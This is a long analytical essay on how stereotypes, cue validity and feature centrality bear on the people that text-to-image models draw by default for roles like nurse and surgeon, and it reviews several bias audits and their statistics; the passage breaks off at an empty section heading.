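The gap has grown from three points to 23. There is less room for error in the other direction, because the true share is already high. Being a woman is representative of nurses compared with all other workers (R = 1.9), and the share of nurses who are women rises from 87.5% in reality to 98% in people's beliefs. This reduces men from one nurse in eight to about one in 56.

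None of this comes from simply mixing up the two probabilities. Someone who did that would think that 87.5% of women were nurses, or that 4% of nurses were women. As Bordalo and colleagues point out, the mix-up would also make people underestimate how many Irish people have red hair, since only a tiny proportion of the world's redheads can be Irish. (Their ratio differs from cue validity too, because it doesn't depend on how large the group is.)

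The stereotype of a group depends heavily on which group it is compared with. The Irish seem red-haired next to other Europeans, but next to the Scots it is more natural to think of them as Catholic. Likewise, the model predicts that people who compare registered nurses with nursing assistants will hardly exaggerate the share of women among registered nurses, because the share is nearly the same in both occupations.

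To test this, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a group of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colours. For others, blue replaced green in the boys' shirts, so only girls wore green. The researchers varied which colours had which role. When the two groups had the same mix, 35% of answers named the less common colour as the most common one, compared with 46% when only one group wore that colour. The girls' shirts were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the comparison with the boys. Four similar designs with 741 participants gave an average effect of about nine percentage points. Experiments with ordered quantities gave weaker results, in the predicted direction for only three of five samples.

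The researchers also compared what Americans believe about liberals and conservatives with what liberals and conservatives say they think. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people overestimated the gap between the two groups, by an average of 0.62 points on six- or seven-point scales. This is impressive, but politics is one of the areas where Jussim already accepts that people exaggerate. For race and gender, Bordalo and colleagues report that many studies found roughly accurate beliefs and others found errors in both directions. The model therefore shows how beliefs about women and nursing could become exaggerated, but not that most people's beliefs are exaggerated.

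### Beliefs that don't respond to evidence

A generalisation may become a stereotype because of how people hold it. The philosopher Lawrence Blum argued in *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004) that stereotypes are false or misleading generalisations held in a way that makes them largely immune to counterevidence. On this view, two people can both say "nurses are women" and only one of them may be stereotyping, depending on how each would respond to counterevidence.

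Some resistance to counterexamples is reasonable, however. Bian and Cimpian describe an experiment in which four-year-olds heard that "pagons", an invented category, are friendly. Children who then saw an unfriendly pagon expected new pagons to be friendly just as often as children who hadn't seen one. Bian and Cimpian take this as a sign that generics are hard to dislodge. But a generalisation that allows exceptions ought to survive one exception. If one nurse in eight is a man, meeting a male nurse shouldn't change anyone's mind about nurses. It would be unreasonable, though, to work for years in hospitals where half the nurses were men and still expect every nurse to be a woman.

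In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Bordalo and colleagues derive this kind of stubbornness from their model. In the model, people overreact to information that confirms a stereotype and ignore information that contradicts it, unless the new information changes which trait is most distinctive of the group. If so, a gradual rise in the number of male nurses might have little effect on people's beliefs as long as nursing remained more distinctive of women than other work.

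Blum's test is hard to apply to an image generator, because the model has no beliefs to defend against counterevidence. Its weights are fixed, so its default depiction of a nurse stays the same however many male nurses there are, until someone retrains the model or changes the prompt.

### Accurate generalisations that do harm

Beeghly thinks stereotypes can limit people's opportunities, worsen inequality and express disrespect whether they are true or false. Some become true because of how a society treats a group. If schools steer girls towards nursing and boys away from it, "nurses are women" will be accurate, and people may then cite that accuracy as a reason to keep doing so.

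Beeghly, drawing on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, describes cultural stereotypes as controlling images, whose social function is to regulate how people see and treat members of a group. For example, a father who tells his crying son that boys don't cry is influencing how the boy will behave. A stereotype can affect people who don't believe it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who is White, once pulled into a petrol station in Detroit to check her car's oil. A Black man walked up with his hands in the air, told her he wasn't there to rob her, and offered to help. They both had to deal with the stereotype even though neither of them accepted it.

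Applied to nursing, this approach focuses on how people use the generalisation. A health service that uses the 87.3% figure to plan a campaign to recruit men wrongs nobody. A patient who assumes that the woman at the bedside is the nurse and the man beside her is the doctor may insult them both. The difficulty is that harm depends on the circumstances, so we can't use it to sort generalisations into good and bad. Beeghly seems content with that. Puddifoot (2026), reviewing Beeghly's recent book on stereotyping, describes its position as "radical pluralism", the view that the wrongs of stereotyping are many and diverse.

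The philosopher Jessie Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond accuracy* that accurate generalisations can have a different fault, one that concerns knowledge rather than morals. In her account, a statistical belief comes with an unstated assumption about the circumstances in which it holds, and that assumption can be wrong even when the number is right. For instance, the figure of 87.3% describes registered nurses in the United States in 2025. Someone who takes it as a fact about nurses in general will make mistakes about other countries and decades, even though the statistic is correct. A generator that gives everyone the same default for "a nurse" could mislead its users in much the same way.

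Munton has also defended neglecting accurate statistics in some cases. Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, argues that beliefs which follow the evidence closely give us knowledge of how things are but can get in the way of learning how they could be. An earlier talk, *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge* (2021), applied the idea to minority groups in children's books. By this reasoning, a picture book in which half the nurses are men could teach a child that men can be nurses. But a reader who took the book as a guide to the workforce would wrongly conclude that half of all nurses are men, and a picture doesn't indicate which way to read it.

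### Prototypes of groups

The prototypes discussed so far are of roles, but people also have prototypes of social groups, which affect who comes to mind when someone mentions "a woman" or "a Black person". Ciosk's doctoral thesis, *Prototypes and Stereotypes in the Intersectional Representation*, distinguishes these prototypes from stereotypes, which are the traits people attach to members of a group. According to the research Ciosk reviews, the prototype of a Black person is a straight Black man, while stereotypes of Black men include being masculine or loud. Prototypes and stereotypes influence each other.

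A related kind of stereotyping treats the members of a group as all alike. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, looked for it in four vision-language models, which take pictures as input and produce text. They gave the models photographs of 40 people, ten each of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and had them write 50 short stories about each person's typical day. All four models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men, and about faces that human raters considered more typical of their gender. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, three of the models wrote more uniform stories about White people than about Black people. This kind of stereotyping is also possible in generated pictures. An image generator could show the right number of women by default but give them all the same age and hairstyle.

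People who belong to more than one group can be poor examples of each. In 2008 the psychologists Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and Richard Eibach called the result *intersectional invisibility*. If people think of Black people as men and of women as White, then Black women match neither prototype, and others may overlook them. Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach argued that this invisibility can protect people, because active prejudice tends to focus on a group's most typical members, but that it also leaves them without recognition. Sesko and Biernat (2010) found evidence of it in memory. Participants were worse at recognising Black women's faces than those of Black men or White people, and more often confused what Black women had said in a conversation with what others had said.

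Psychologists disagree about how race and gender combine to affect how typical a person seems. On an additive account, being a woman and being Black each make someone seem a less typical person, and both effects apply to Black women. On an interactive account, Black women seem even less typical than those two effects together would make them. Frequency alone can't explain the pattern, since about half of all Black people are women. Ciosk suggests that social status also contributes.

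Counting sex and race separately can hide this problem. Among American registered nurses, 87.3% are women and 16.0% are Black. If Black nurses are as likely to be women as other nurses are, a hundred representative pictures would include about 14 Black women. But a generator could produce 84 women who aren't Black, three Black women and 13 Black men. Those pictures would match the workforce on sex and on race but leave out most of the Black women.

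## Which features a role depends on

Counting couldn't show whether the role of nurse in the invented town depended on wearing a uniform or on being a woman, so a more useful test is what else would have to change if a feature were removed. If nurses stopped looking after patients, they would have little use for their training or uniforms and no reason to be on a ward, whereas the training, uniforms and patient care could all stay the same if men replaced the women there.

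The *centrality* of a feature is the degree to which a concept's other features depend on it. Sloman, Love and Ahn (1997), in *Feature Centrality and Conceptual Coherence*, compare a central feature to the bottom book in a stack, which can't be removed without shifting the rest. The same feature can be central in one concept and not in another. Roundness is central to a wheel, which would be useless without it, but people can easily imagine an orange that isn't round because little else about an orange depends on its shape.

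A *role-defining feature* is one that is highly central to the concept of a role, as caring for patients is to the concept of a nurse. A *demographic correlate* is a group attribute, such as sex or race, that is common among people in the role but that the role does not depend on.

### Common features and central ones

Del Pinal and Spaulding (2018), in *Conceptual centrality and implicit bias*, use American taxis to show that a feature can have high cue validity without being central to a concept. Taxis in the United States are typically yellow, which sets them apart from other cars. But little else about a taxi depends on being yellow, and another conspicuous colour would do just as well. A tiger's heart is the opposite case. Almost everything a tiger does depends on having a heart, but the feature has very low cue validity because so many other animals have one.

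Two concepts can also share a feature that is equally common in both but more central to one. Most office chairs and most breakfast chairs have backs. People sit in office chairs for hours, which would be uncomfortable without a back, whereas a stool is fine for a short breakfast. Counting how many chairs of each kind have backs would not reveal this difference.

Cohen's two readings of a generic are both about how common a property is. A generic such as "surgeons are men" can also mean that other features of surgeons, such as their skill, depend on their being men. Del Pinal and Spaulding distinguish beliefs about how common a property is from beliefs about dependence because different evidence counts against each. A count of surgeons can refute the claim that most are men, but someone who thinks surgical skill comes from being a man can accept any count and regard the women as exceptions.

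They also argue that central features survive changes of context better than common ones. Many people associate lions with manes, but when they think of a baby lion or a lioness, they drop the mane and still assume that the animal's parents were lions. The same test works for roles. A surgeon in a field hospital may have no proper operating theatre, and a surgeon on holiday isn't wearing a gown, but both have had surgical training.

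### A small network for "surgeon"

Sloman and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They write $d_{ij}$ for how strongly feature j depends on feature i, and $c_i(t)$ for the centrality of feature i after t rounds of calculation. Each round updates every feature by the rule

$$c_i(t+1) = \sum_j d_{ij}\, c_j(t)$$

In words, a feature's new score is the sum of the scores of the features that depend on it, each multiplied by the strength of the dependence. A feature therefore gains more from supporting a central feature than from supporting a trivial one. All the scores start at 0.5, and the program repeats the step until their proportions stop changing. (Mathematically, they approach the eigenvector of the matrix of dependencies with the largest eigenvalue.)

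This worked example for "surgeon" uses strengths from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). I invented the strengths, but each has a reason.

| Feature | What depends on it, and how strongly | Score after one round | Settled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on patients | Training (2), theatre (3), gown (3) | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Has surgical training | Operating (3) | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Works in an operating theatre | Operating (2), training (1) | 1.5 | 0.66 |
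| Wears a gown | Operating (1) | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Is a man | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Surgeons need training to operate, and they train because they are going to operate, so those two features depend on each other. Operating depends a little on the gown, which helps keep the wound clean. After one round, the score for operating is 0.5 × (2 + 3 + 3) = 4. The last column shows the scores after many rounds, scaled so that the highest is 1.

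Being a man scores zero because nothing in the table depends on it. Some things about a surgeon's day do depend on sex, such as which changing room the surgeon uses. If we add the changing room to the network and make it depend on sex with a strength of 3, being a man still ends up at zero under the repeated rule, because nothing depends on the changing room. A simple sum of the dependencies on each feature would rate being a man as highly as having surgical training.

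The rule describes how people think fairly well, though the tests were small. Sloman and colleagues studied four concepts, none of them a social role. They gave 20 students 41 features of chairs, acoustic guitars, apples and robins, and asked them to draw arrows from each feature to the features it depended on, marking each arrow as one of three strengths. They then compared the resulting scores with other students' judgments of how hard it was to do without each feature. Averaged over the four concepts, the rank correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.77 in absolute value, depending on how the question was worded. For chairs they were above 0.9, but one of the correlations for guitars was only 0.11 and one for robins only 0.15. A version that ignored the direction of the arrows did worse on all four concepts, which supports the idea that a feature's importance depends on whether other features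 depend on it, and not just on whether it is connected to them.

### Four ways to ask

Most people can't write out a table of dependencies, so Sloman and colleagues asked four simpler questions about a member of the category that lacks the feature but is otherwise normal. How surprised would you be to meet one? How easily can you imagine one? How good an example of the category would it be? How similar is it to an ideal member of the category? The table lists the answers one would expect for surgeons if people judged by dependence alone.

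| Measure | A surgeon who does not operate | A surgeon who is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | High | Low |
| Ease of imagining | Hard | Easy |
| Goodness of example | Poor | As good as a man |
| Similarity to an ideal | Low | As close as a man |

Real answers would be messier, partly because people imagine something other than what they were asked to without noticing. Asked to imagine a surgeon who doesn't operate, someone may think of a retired surgeon, or one with an injured hand, and report that it was easy. Sloman and colleagues found that some students couldn't imagine a real robin that wasn't alive, so they imagined a toy or a decomposing one, which made a highly central feature seem dispensable. The researchers discarded about 9% of the ease-of-imagining items because students admitted they had drastically changed their idea of the thing.

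Familiarity may affect the answers for "a surgeon who is a woman". Most surgeons are men, so a patient might be a little surprised to meet a woman surgeon without thinking that anything about the job depends on the surgeon's sex. Goodness of example is a standard measure of typicality, so it can reflect how common men are among surgeons. Similarity to an ideal has a further problem, because Sloman and colleagues defined an ideal member as having all the category's features, including the dispensable ones. If "male" is listed as a feature of surgeons, a woman falls short of the ideal by definition.

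The four centrality measures correlated strongly with one another (0.79 to 0.88 in absolute value) but hardly at all with cue validity (0.15 or less). They also correlated with category validity, measured by people's estimates of how many members have the feature (0.66 to 0.75 in absolute value). Del Pinal and Spaulding describe the centrality measures as uncorrelated with all the statistical measures, including category validity. That is wrong about category validity, which is what scrubs and being a woman have in common.

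Some of the overlap is harmless, because a feature on which much depends will usually be common. Almost all chairs have seats, for example. But believing that other features depend on a feature can also make it seem more common, as another of Sloman and colleagues' experiments showed. They gave 29 students profiles of 24 young men from a community in Malaysia, each with or without a tattoo, a scar and a cheek piercing. Some students read that nobody could receive the scar without first having the tattoo, and that the piercing was unrelated to either. For other students, the marks swapped roles. The unrelated mark was the most common, at 67%, but students estimated 44% on average. The mark that another depended on was slightly rarer, at 63%, and their average estimate was 57%. They also judged that mark harder to do without than the unrelated one. So an estimate of how many surgeons are men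 may partly reflect a belief about what surgery requires.

A low score on the four measures is therefore good evidence that people don't think a role depends on a feature, but a high score could come from either dependence or familiarity alone.

### The surgeon riddle

A father and his son are in a car accident. The father dies, and the son goes to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. One simple explanation is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

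In *When a stereotype dumbfounds*, Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues (2022) put versions of this riddle to nearly 7,000 people in seven studies. In one study, which used a nationally representative American sample, 82% of the people who were new to the riddle and heard the classic version didn't suggest the mother.

Some of the 82% did solve the riddle. About half of the people who heard the classic version said that the surgeon was another father, and in a smaller sample most such answers were stepfathers, adoptive fathers or gay couples, all of which are logical. Another 27% gave answers that made little sense, for example that the surgeon was a ghost. Still, of the people who named a parent, nearly three in four made the surgeon a man. Presenting the puzzle as a story instead of a riddle, in case people were looking for a clever answer, made no significant difference. Across all the versions,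 73% of women and 74% of men didn't say the surgeon was the mother.

This might reflect frequency, since only 22% of American general surgeons are women. Morehouse and colleagues tested that explanation by changing the job.

| Job in the riddle | Women's share of the job in the US | People who suggested the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 22% | 14.7% |
| Doctor | 36% | 9.5% |
| Paediatrician | 64% | 25.4% |

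If people's answers had matched the workforce, most people would have suggested that the paediatrician was the mother. In a reversed version, with a mother, a daughter and a nurse, 16.4% suggested that the nurse was the father. This result is less informative because only about one in eight American registered nurses is a man, so frequency alone could explain it.

The riddle also tests whether people think of a woman surgeon unprompted, which is slightly different from how easily they can imagine one. If asked directly whether they can imagine a woman who is a surgeon, most people would presumably say yes at once. The riddle is closer to asking an image generator for "a surgeon" and seeing who appears, and small changes of wording matter in the riddle too. When the victim was the man's "child" instead of his "son", the share of people who didn't think of the mother fell from 82% to 63%. Changing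 "son" to "daughter" lowered it only to 77%, which was not a significant change.

Other results from the national sample pose a bigger problem for the test of centrality. People who thought men are naturally better suited to surgery were 15% more likely to miss the mother than people who thought both sexes equally suited, but people's estimates of how many surgeons are men did not predict whether they missed her. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people think being a man is part of what makes someone able to operate.

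Their network for "surgeon" would have an extra arrow. If that arrow has a strength of 2 and makes operating depend on being a man, the settled score for being a man in the table rises from 0 to 0.48, twice the score of the gown, and all the other scores stay the same. The formula would then rank sex as a more important feature of surgeons than what they wear in theatre. The arithmetic is correct, but centrality describes a concept, and people can be mistaken about which features depend on which.

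So someone has to check the arrows against the world. To find out whether one thing depends on another, we change one and see what happens to the other. An example from Del Pinal and Spaulding, who use it for another purpose, shows why this is necessary. People with yellow teeth are more likely to get lung cancer, but whitening their teeth won't protect them, because smoking causes both. An operation can't safely go ahead if the surgeon has no training, but it can if an equally trained surgeon of the other sex takes over, as the work of women surgeons shows. So however many people would draw it, the arrow from operating to being a man is an error.

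The best available test therefore has two steps. The first is to use the four measures, or a drawing of the network, to find which features people treat as central. The second is to check whether each dependency that involves a demographic attribute holds when comparing real cases that differ only in that attribute.

### Professors who must be hardworking

A bias can also lie in how people think features depend on one another, even if they think the features are equally common in men and women. In their draft *Conceptual Centrality and Gender Biases*, Del Pinal, Madva and Reuter looked for this kind of bias in people's ideas about professors. Leslie and colleagues (2015) had found fewer women in academic fields whose members believe that success requires brilliance. Del Pinal and colleagues ask how a stereotype that women have less raw brilliance could be part of the concept of a female professor.

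In one study, 190 people estimated what percentage of either male or female professors are very smart or really hardworking. In another, 130 people rated how likely it was that a professor called Mary or Jack had one of these qualities. Neither study found a significant difference between male and female professors. The researchers then asked about 90 people to list five typical features of Mary or of Jack. They told 87 others that becoming a professor is difficult and that Mary (or Jack) had recently become one, and asked them to complete the conclusion "therefore she (or he) must be ...".

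| Task | Smart: men | Smart: women | Hardworking: men | Hardworking: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of professors | 76.1% | 75.8% | 61.3% | 67.8% |
| People who listed the trait as typical | 72% | 77% | 21% | 40% |
| People who gave it as the explanation | 27.5% | 27.8% | 27.5% | 38.9% |

On the draft's interpretation, people think male and female professors are equally smart, but that the women had to work harder to become professors. Hard work would then be more central to the concept of a female professor, much as the back is more central to the concept of an office chair.

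The idea is interesting, but these numbers don't establish it. The draft reports both gaps for hard work as significant, but a standard comparison of two proportions, using the draft's own counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the listed traits and 0.26 for the explanations. If there were no real difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the explanations would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. The estimated shares also differ in the same direction, by 6.5 points, so the contrast between explanations and frequencies is less sharp than it sounds. The published version, *Stereotypes, Conceptual Centrality and Gender Bias* (2017), concludes from a series of studies that the dependency networks in people's concepts of academics do encode a bias about gender and brilliance, but the draft's figures are at most weak evidence of it.

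Even a reliable difference would have more than one explanation. Someone who completes the argument with "hardworking" for Mary may think that women face more obstacles, or may hold the demeaning belief that they have less natural talent. The draft raises both possibilities but doesn't choose between them.

In a comment on the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Del Pinal and Spaulding, "Conceptual Centrality and Implicit Bias"*, Madva says that a biased dependency between features can matter even when it is far from central to a concept. For example, people may think that women's brilliance relies more on hard work than men's does, whether or not either quality is central to being a professor. Madva also says that researchers have not yet tested whether people who reject the biased statement still show the bias on other measures, which would be a key test of whether such biases are implicit.

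A set of pictures could have the same kind of fault. Suppose half the surgeons in a batch are women, but the men hold scalpels and the women hold clipboards. The numbers of men and women would be equal, but the pictures would still show the role differently depending on the surgeon's sex.

### Hard cases

Surgeons and nurses are easy cases because nothing in the work depends on sex. For other roles, there is more reason to show an attribute associated with the role, and that reason varies from role to role.

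| Why the attribute is there | Example | What would have to change for it to be otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A nun is a woman | The meaning of the word |
| Institutional rule | The pope is a man | The rules of the Catholic Church |
| History | The Apollo 11 astronauts were White men | Nothing can change it now |
| Place | Most nurses in Lagos are Black | The place in the prompt |
| Current frequency | Most American registered nurses are women | Who takes the job |

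Centrality gives the wrong answer for nuns, because being a woman is part of what "nun" means. Little else about a nun's life depends on it. A man could take the same vows, keep the same hours of prayer and live in the same kind of community, but he would be a monk. Sloman and colleagues make the same point with a blue beret. It is easy to imagine the beret in yellow, since only the colour has to change, but it would no longer be a blue beret.

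The researchers tested the distinction with 17 students, using nine specific categories and nine broader ones. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how hard it was to imagine a thing without a certain feature and how much its name depended on that feature. For features of specific categories, such as a cardinal's redness, the averages were 2.8 and 5.4. For features of broader categories, such as birds' wings, the averages were closer, at 4.3 and 5.9. The researchers picked the features to bring out the difference, so the results show that it exists but not how often it arises.

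We therefore need to ask both what else would change and whether the word would still apply. A grandfather can bake, knit and mind the children, but he isn't a grandmother. Researchers who remove gender from language models often keep lists of words like "grandmother" so that they can leave them alone. Asking whether the word would still apply also shows that some words only seem to depend on gender. A man can be a midwife, even though the word ends in "wife".

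A pope has to be a man because of an institutional rule, whereas a nun is a woman by definition. The Catholic Church ordains only men, and the pope is its most senior bishop. If the Church changed that rule, a woman could be pope without any change to the word's meaning. Until then, an ordinary picture of a pope shows a man, and a picture of a female pope shows something the Church doesn't allow.

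A centrality score doesn't show whether a dependence is of this kind or the kind that links surgery to training. In another experiment, Sloman and colleagues invented diseases whose symptoms formed a chain. They told 25 students that each symptom caused the next, that it merely came before the next, or that the next one depended on it in some unspecified way. In all three cases, the students found it harder to imagine a patient without the first symptom than one without the last, by two to three points on a nine-point scale. The difference was not significant when no relation between the symptoms was stated. People seem to notice that one thing depends on another but pay little attention to why. The reason matters here because an institution can repeal a rule but can't remove a surgeon's need for training.

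**History.** When a prompt names a real event or person, the picture should match the facts. A picture of "the Apollo 11 astronauts" should show Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins, regardless of who works as an astronaut today. Cao and Banaji make a similar point about individuals in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*. Suppose Jonathan and Elizabeth are a doctor and a nurse, but we don't know which is which. With no other information, base rates favour Jonathan as the doctor, while fairness favours neither. Once we learn who the doctor is, neither principle matters.

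A date alone determines fewer of a person's features than an event does, and how many it determines depends on the role. Every United States senator in 1850 was a White man, so "a US senator in 1850" specifies both sex and race. The prompt "a farmer in 1850" leaves both open because it doesn't say where the farm is. Much of the trouble with the historical pictures that Google's Gemini generated in 2024 came from treating historically fixed details as open.

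Naming a location gives a better estimate of how likely each feature is for the person in the prompt, but it usually doesn't determine those features. Most nurses in Lagos are Black, though a nurse there could have come from anywhere.

**Current frequency.** This category covers common attributes that the role's meaning, rules, history and place don't explain, as with female nurses, male surgeons and yellow taxis. Such an attribute can be very common, and exceptions can surprise people, but the role would not have to change if the proportions did.

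Attributes need sorting rather than roles, because one role often has several kinds of attributes. Church rules require a pope to be a man but not to be European, although most popes have been. A nun is a woman by definition, and her order may require her to wear a habit, but she can be of any race.

### White coats and glasses

Clothes and props can be conventions too. If a professor takes off her glasses, she may have trouble reading, but her research, teaching and post stay the same. People wear glasses because of their eyesight, and a generator that puts them on every professor is drawing a stock character. A doctor's white coat is also a convention. A psychiatrist in a jumper is still a doctor, and a patient's treatment doesn't depend on the colour of the doctor's clothes. By the test of centrality, a generator has no more reason to give every doctor a white coat than to make every doctor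 the same sex.

But the coat is useful in a picture in a way it isn't in a consultation, because the most central features of many roles, such as a medical degree, a nursing licence or ten years of surgical training, can't be seen in a photograph. The viewer has to infer them from a coat, a stethoscope or a gown, which score low on centrality but have high cue validity in the right setting. If a picture leaves out every feature that the role doesn't depend on, it may show only a person in a room.

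Sex can work as a cue in the same way, as it did in the invented hospital, but other cues can identify a role without implying anything about who is able to do the work. A person of either sex changing a dressing at a bedside looks like a nurse, because the picture shows something the role depends on.

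## What image models show when the prompt does not say

Four influential audits of what image models depict by default appeared in 2023. Naik and Nushi published one, Bianchi and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, Cho and colleagues built a bias test called DALL-Eval, and Luccioni and colleagues examined pictures of 150 occupations. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), the pictures followed historical stereotypes more closely than the current workforce, and most of the people in them were male and White. Those models are now old, but later studies mostly use the same method of counting who appears in many pictures.

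### Everyday scenes

Most early audits covered only jobs. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used 3,217 prompts that didn't state the person's gender, such as "a person at the hospital". They covered 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. The study also replaced "a person" in each prompt with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". Five open models, two from the Flux family and three versions of Stable Diffusion, each made 200 pictures per prompt, about 3.2 million in all.

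One program cropped the people from each picture, and a vision-language model labelled each crop as female, male or unclear. Without cropping, a car in the background might have led the model to label someone as male. The researchers discarded pictures with no people, no recognisable gender, or both men and women, which left about 2.3 million. They then grouped similar prompts and averaged the share of women across the five models.

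| Type of prompt | Group | Pictures showing women |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Baby care | 88% |
| Activity | Laundry | 68% |
| Activity | Regular work | 34% |
| Activity | Gaming | 9% |
| Place | School | 68% |
| Place | Parking and storage | 10% |
| Object | Jewellery and similar items | 77% |
| Object | Musical instruments | 27% |
| Occupation | Nursing | 96% |
| Occupation | Construction | 1% |

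Men were the usual default, and women were the majority mainly in scenes with traditionally feminine associations. Both tendencies appeared with musical instruments. Most of the people shown were men, but flutes and violins produced more women than drums and guitars did, as common stereotypes would predict. The results were most extreme for occupations, most of which produced almost only men, so audits that cover only jobs measure the defaults where they are most skewed.

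One of the most extreme figures is probably an artefact of the filter. Only 2% of the pictures for activities involving a son showed women. The filter would normally have removed a picture of a mother with her son, because it contains both a female and a male, but kept a picture of a father with his son.

*Amplification* means that a default distribution is more lopsided than the data or population it is compared with. Girrbach and colleagues compared the models' images with the American workforce for 365 of the occupations. Depending on the model, the men's share was higher in the images than in the workforce for 79% to 88% of the mostly male occupations, while the women's share was higher for only 41% to 63% of the mostly female ones. The study counts the remaining cases as "reduced" bias, which is misleading because they include reversals. If 60% of the people in a job are women and a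 model draws only men, the bias counts as reduced even though the images are more lopsided than the workforce.

### Five hospital jobs

Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (*Beyond the Prompt*, 2025) studied fewer jobs but labelled every picture by hand. They asked six open models for portraits of a cardiologist, a hospital director, a nurse, a paramedic and a surgeon. They specified a portrait because "a surgeon" alone often produced a group of people. The prompts put "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate", "neutral" or no adjective before "portrait". The researchers generated 100 pictures for each combination of model, job and adjective condition, 15,000 in total. The table shows how many of the 100 pictures were of men when the prompt had no adjective.

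| Model | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Surgeon | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 99 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen-Image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 90 | 20 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 99 | 99 | 79 | 98 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97 | 84 | 82 | 100 | 0 |

The adjectives made no difference for nurses, as none of the 3,000 pictures across all the models and wordings showed a man. If a model drew men as often as they occur among American registered nurses, the chance of 100 pictures in a row without a man would be about one in 800,000. This is the exaggeration Rosch described, in which "most" becomes "all".

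The models' defaults vary more for surgeons. According to the paper's abstract, all of them drew surgeons predominantly as men, but 83 of FLUX.1-dev's 100 surgeons were women. In the United States, 22% of general surgeons are women, so the model's images skew toward women about as much as the profession skews toward men.

Adjectives unrelated to sex could greatly change how many men and women the models drew. FLUX.1-dev drew 5 men among 100 surgeons for a "beautiful" portrait and 67 for a "corporate" one. Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" tends to produce more men and "beautiful" more women, but there are exceptions. HiDream drew 72 male hospital directors with no adjective, 46 with "neutral" and 25 with "corporate", so even "neutral" can shift the distribution. The default therefore depends on both the model and the wording of the prompt.

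### Newer and commercial models

Newer models are not reliably more balanced. Gupta and Brown used each of four versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 2,000 pictures covering 20 occupations. Men made up 77.0% of the people in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in XL and 70.1% in 3 Medium.

Audits of commercial models are fewer and narrower. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) asked GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". Each model generated 400 images per prompt. Over 96% of the people looked White in both models' images, but Gemini's were mostly women and GPT's mostly men. Job stereotypes can't explain either result, because the prompts mentioned no jobs. Balestrio sent the prompts through the companies' APIs, so an app that rewrites prompts first might give different results.

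*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) tested Midjourney, another commercial generator, with two prompts for each of 67 occupations, one naming the job and one describing the role. Men appeared in 82% of the pictures from job names and 66% of those from descriptions. With only one picture per prompt, the test can't establish the default for any particular job, but it suggests that a job's name can be more strongly associated with men than a description of the work.

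### Objects for women, objects for men

In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual question by naming a group of people in the prompt and examining how the depicted object changed. They asked five models for pictures of eight kinds of object, including cars, laptops and cups. Prompts either named no group ("car, one product only, no people") or named one of nine groups defined by age, gender or ethnicity ("car for women, one product only, no people"). They made 20 pictures for each prompt with each model, 8,000 in all. A vision-language model then recorded eight attributes of each picture, such as the object's colour and the background.

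Naming a group often changed the object completely. GPT Image-1 drew a sedan every time it was asked for a car, and a hatchback every time it was asked for a car for young adults. Flux.2 Pro made all 20 laptops for women rose gold, and so did Nano Banana 2, a more recent Google model that the researchers tested separately. Asked for a cup for women, Flux.2 Pro and Imagen 4 drew menstrual cups. The paper treats this as the most extreme bias in the study, though "a cup for women" could mean a menstrual cup.

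To measure these changes, Choi and colleagues compared the distribution P of an attribute under the plain prompt with its distribution Q when the prompt named a group. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}$$

Here v runs over the attribute's values and M is the average of P and Q. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no values in common. Its average over attributes, objects and models was lowest for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234), and highest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295).

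The researchers take this as a sign that the plain objects are implicitly designed for people who are middle-aged and White. That may be right, but "for middle-aged people" also suggests very few changes to an object, whereas "for elderly people" suggests particular ones. GPT Image-1, for example, gave most laptops for elderly people large keys. These might help someone with poor eyesight, but a rose gold finish makes no difference to how a woman uses a laptop.

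The study's best-known figure is that in 852 cases, all 20 pictures had the same value for an attribute. The paper gives this as 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and group, but there are only 360 such combinations. The percentage fits a total of 3,200, which counts each of the eight attributes separately and includes the plain prompts. Some of the uniformity therefore has nothing to do with demographic groups, as with the sedans GPT Image-1 drew from the plain prompt.

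Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by an average of 31% in the three models tested with this phrase. In GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image, the pictures within each group also became more alike, but the change in uniformity was not significant across the three models.

### What the labels measure

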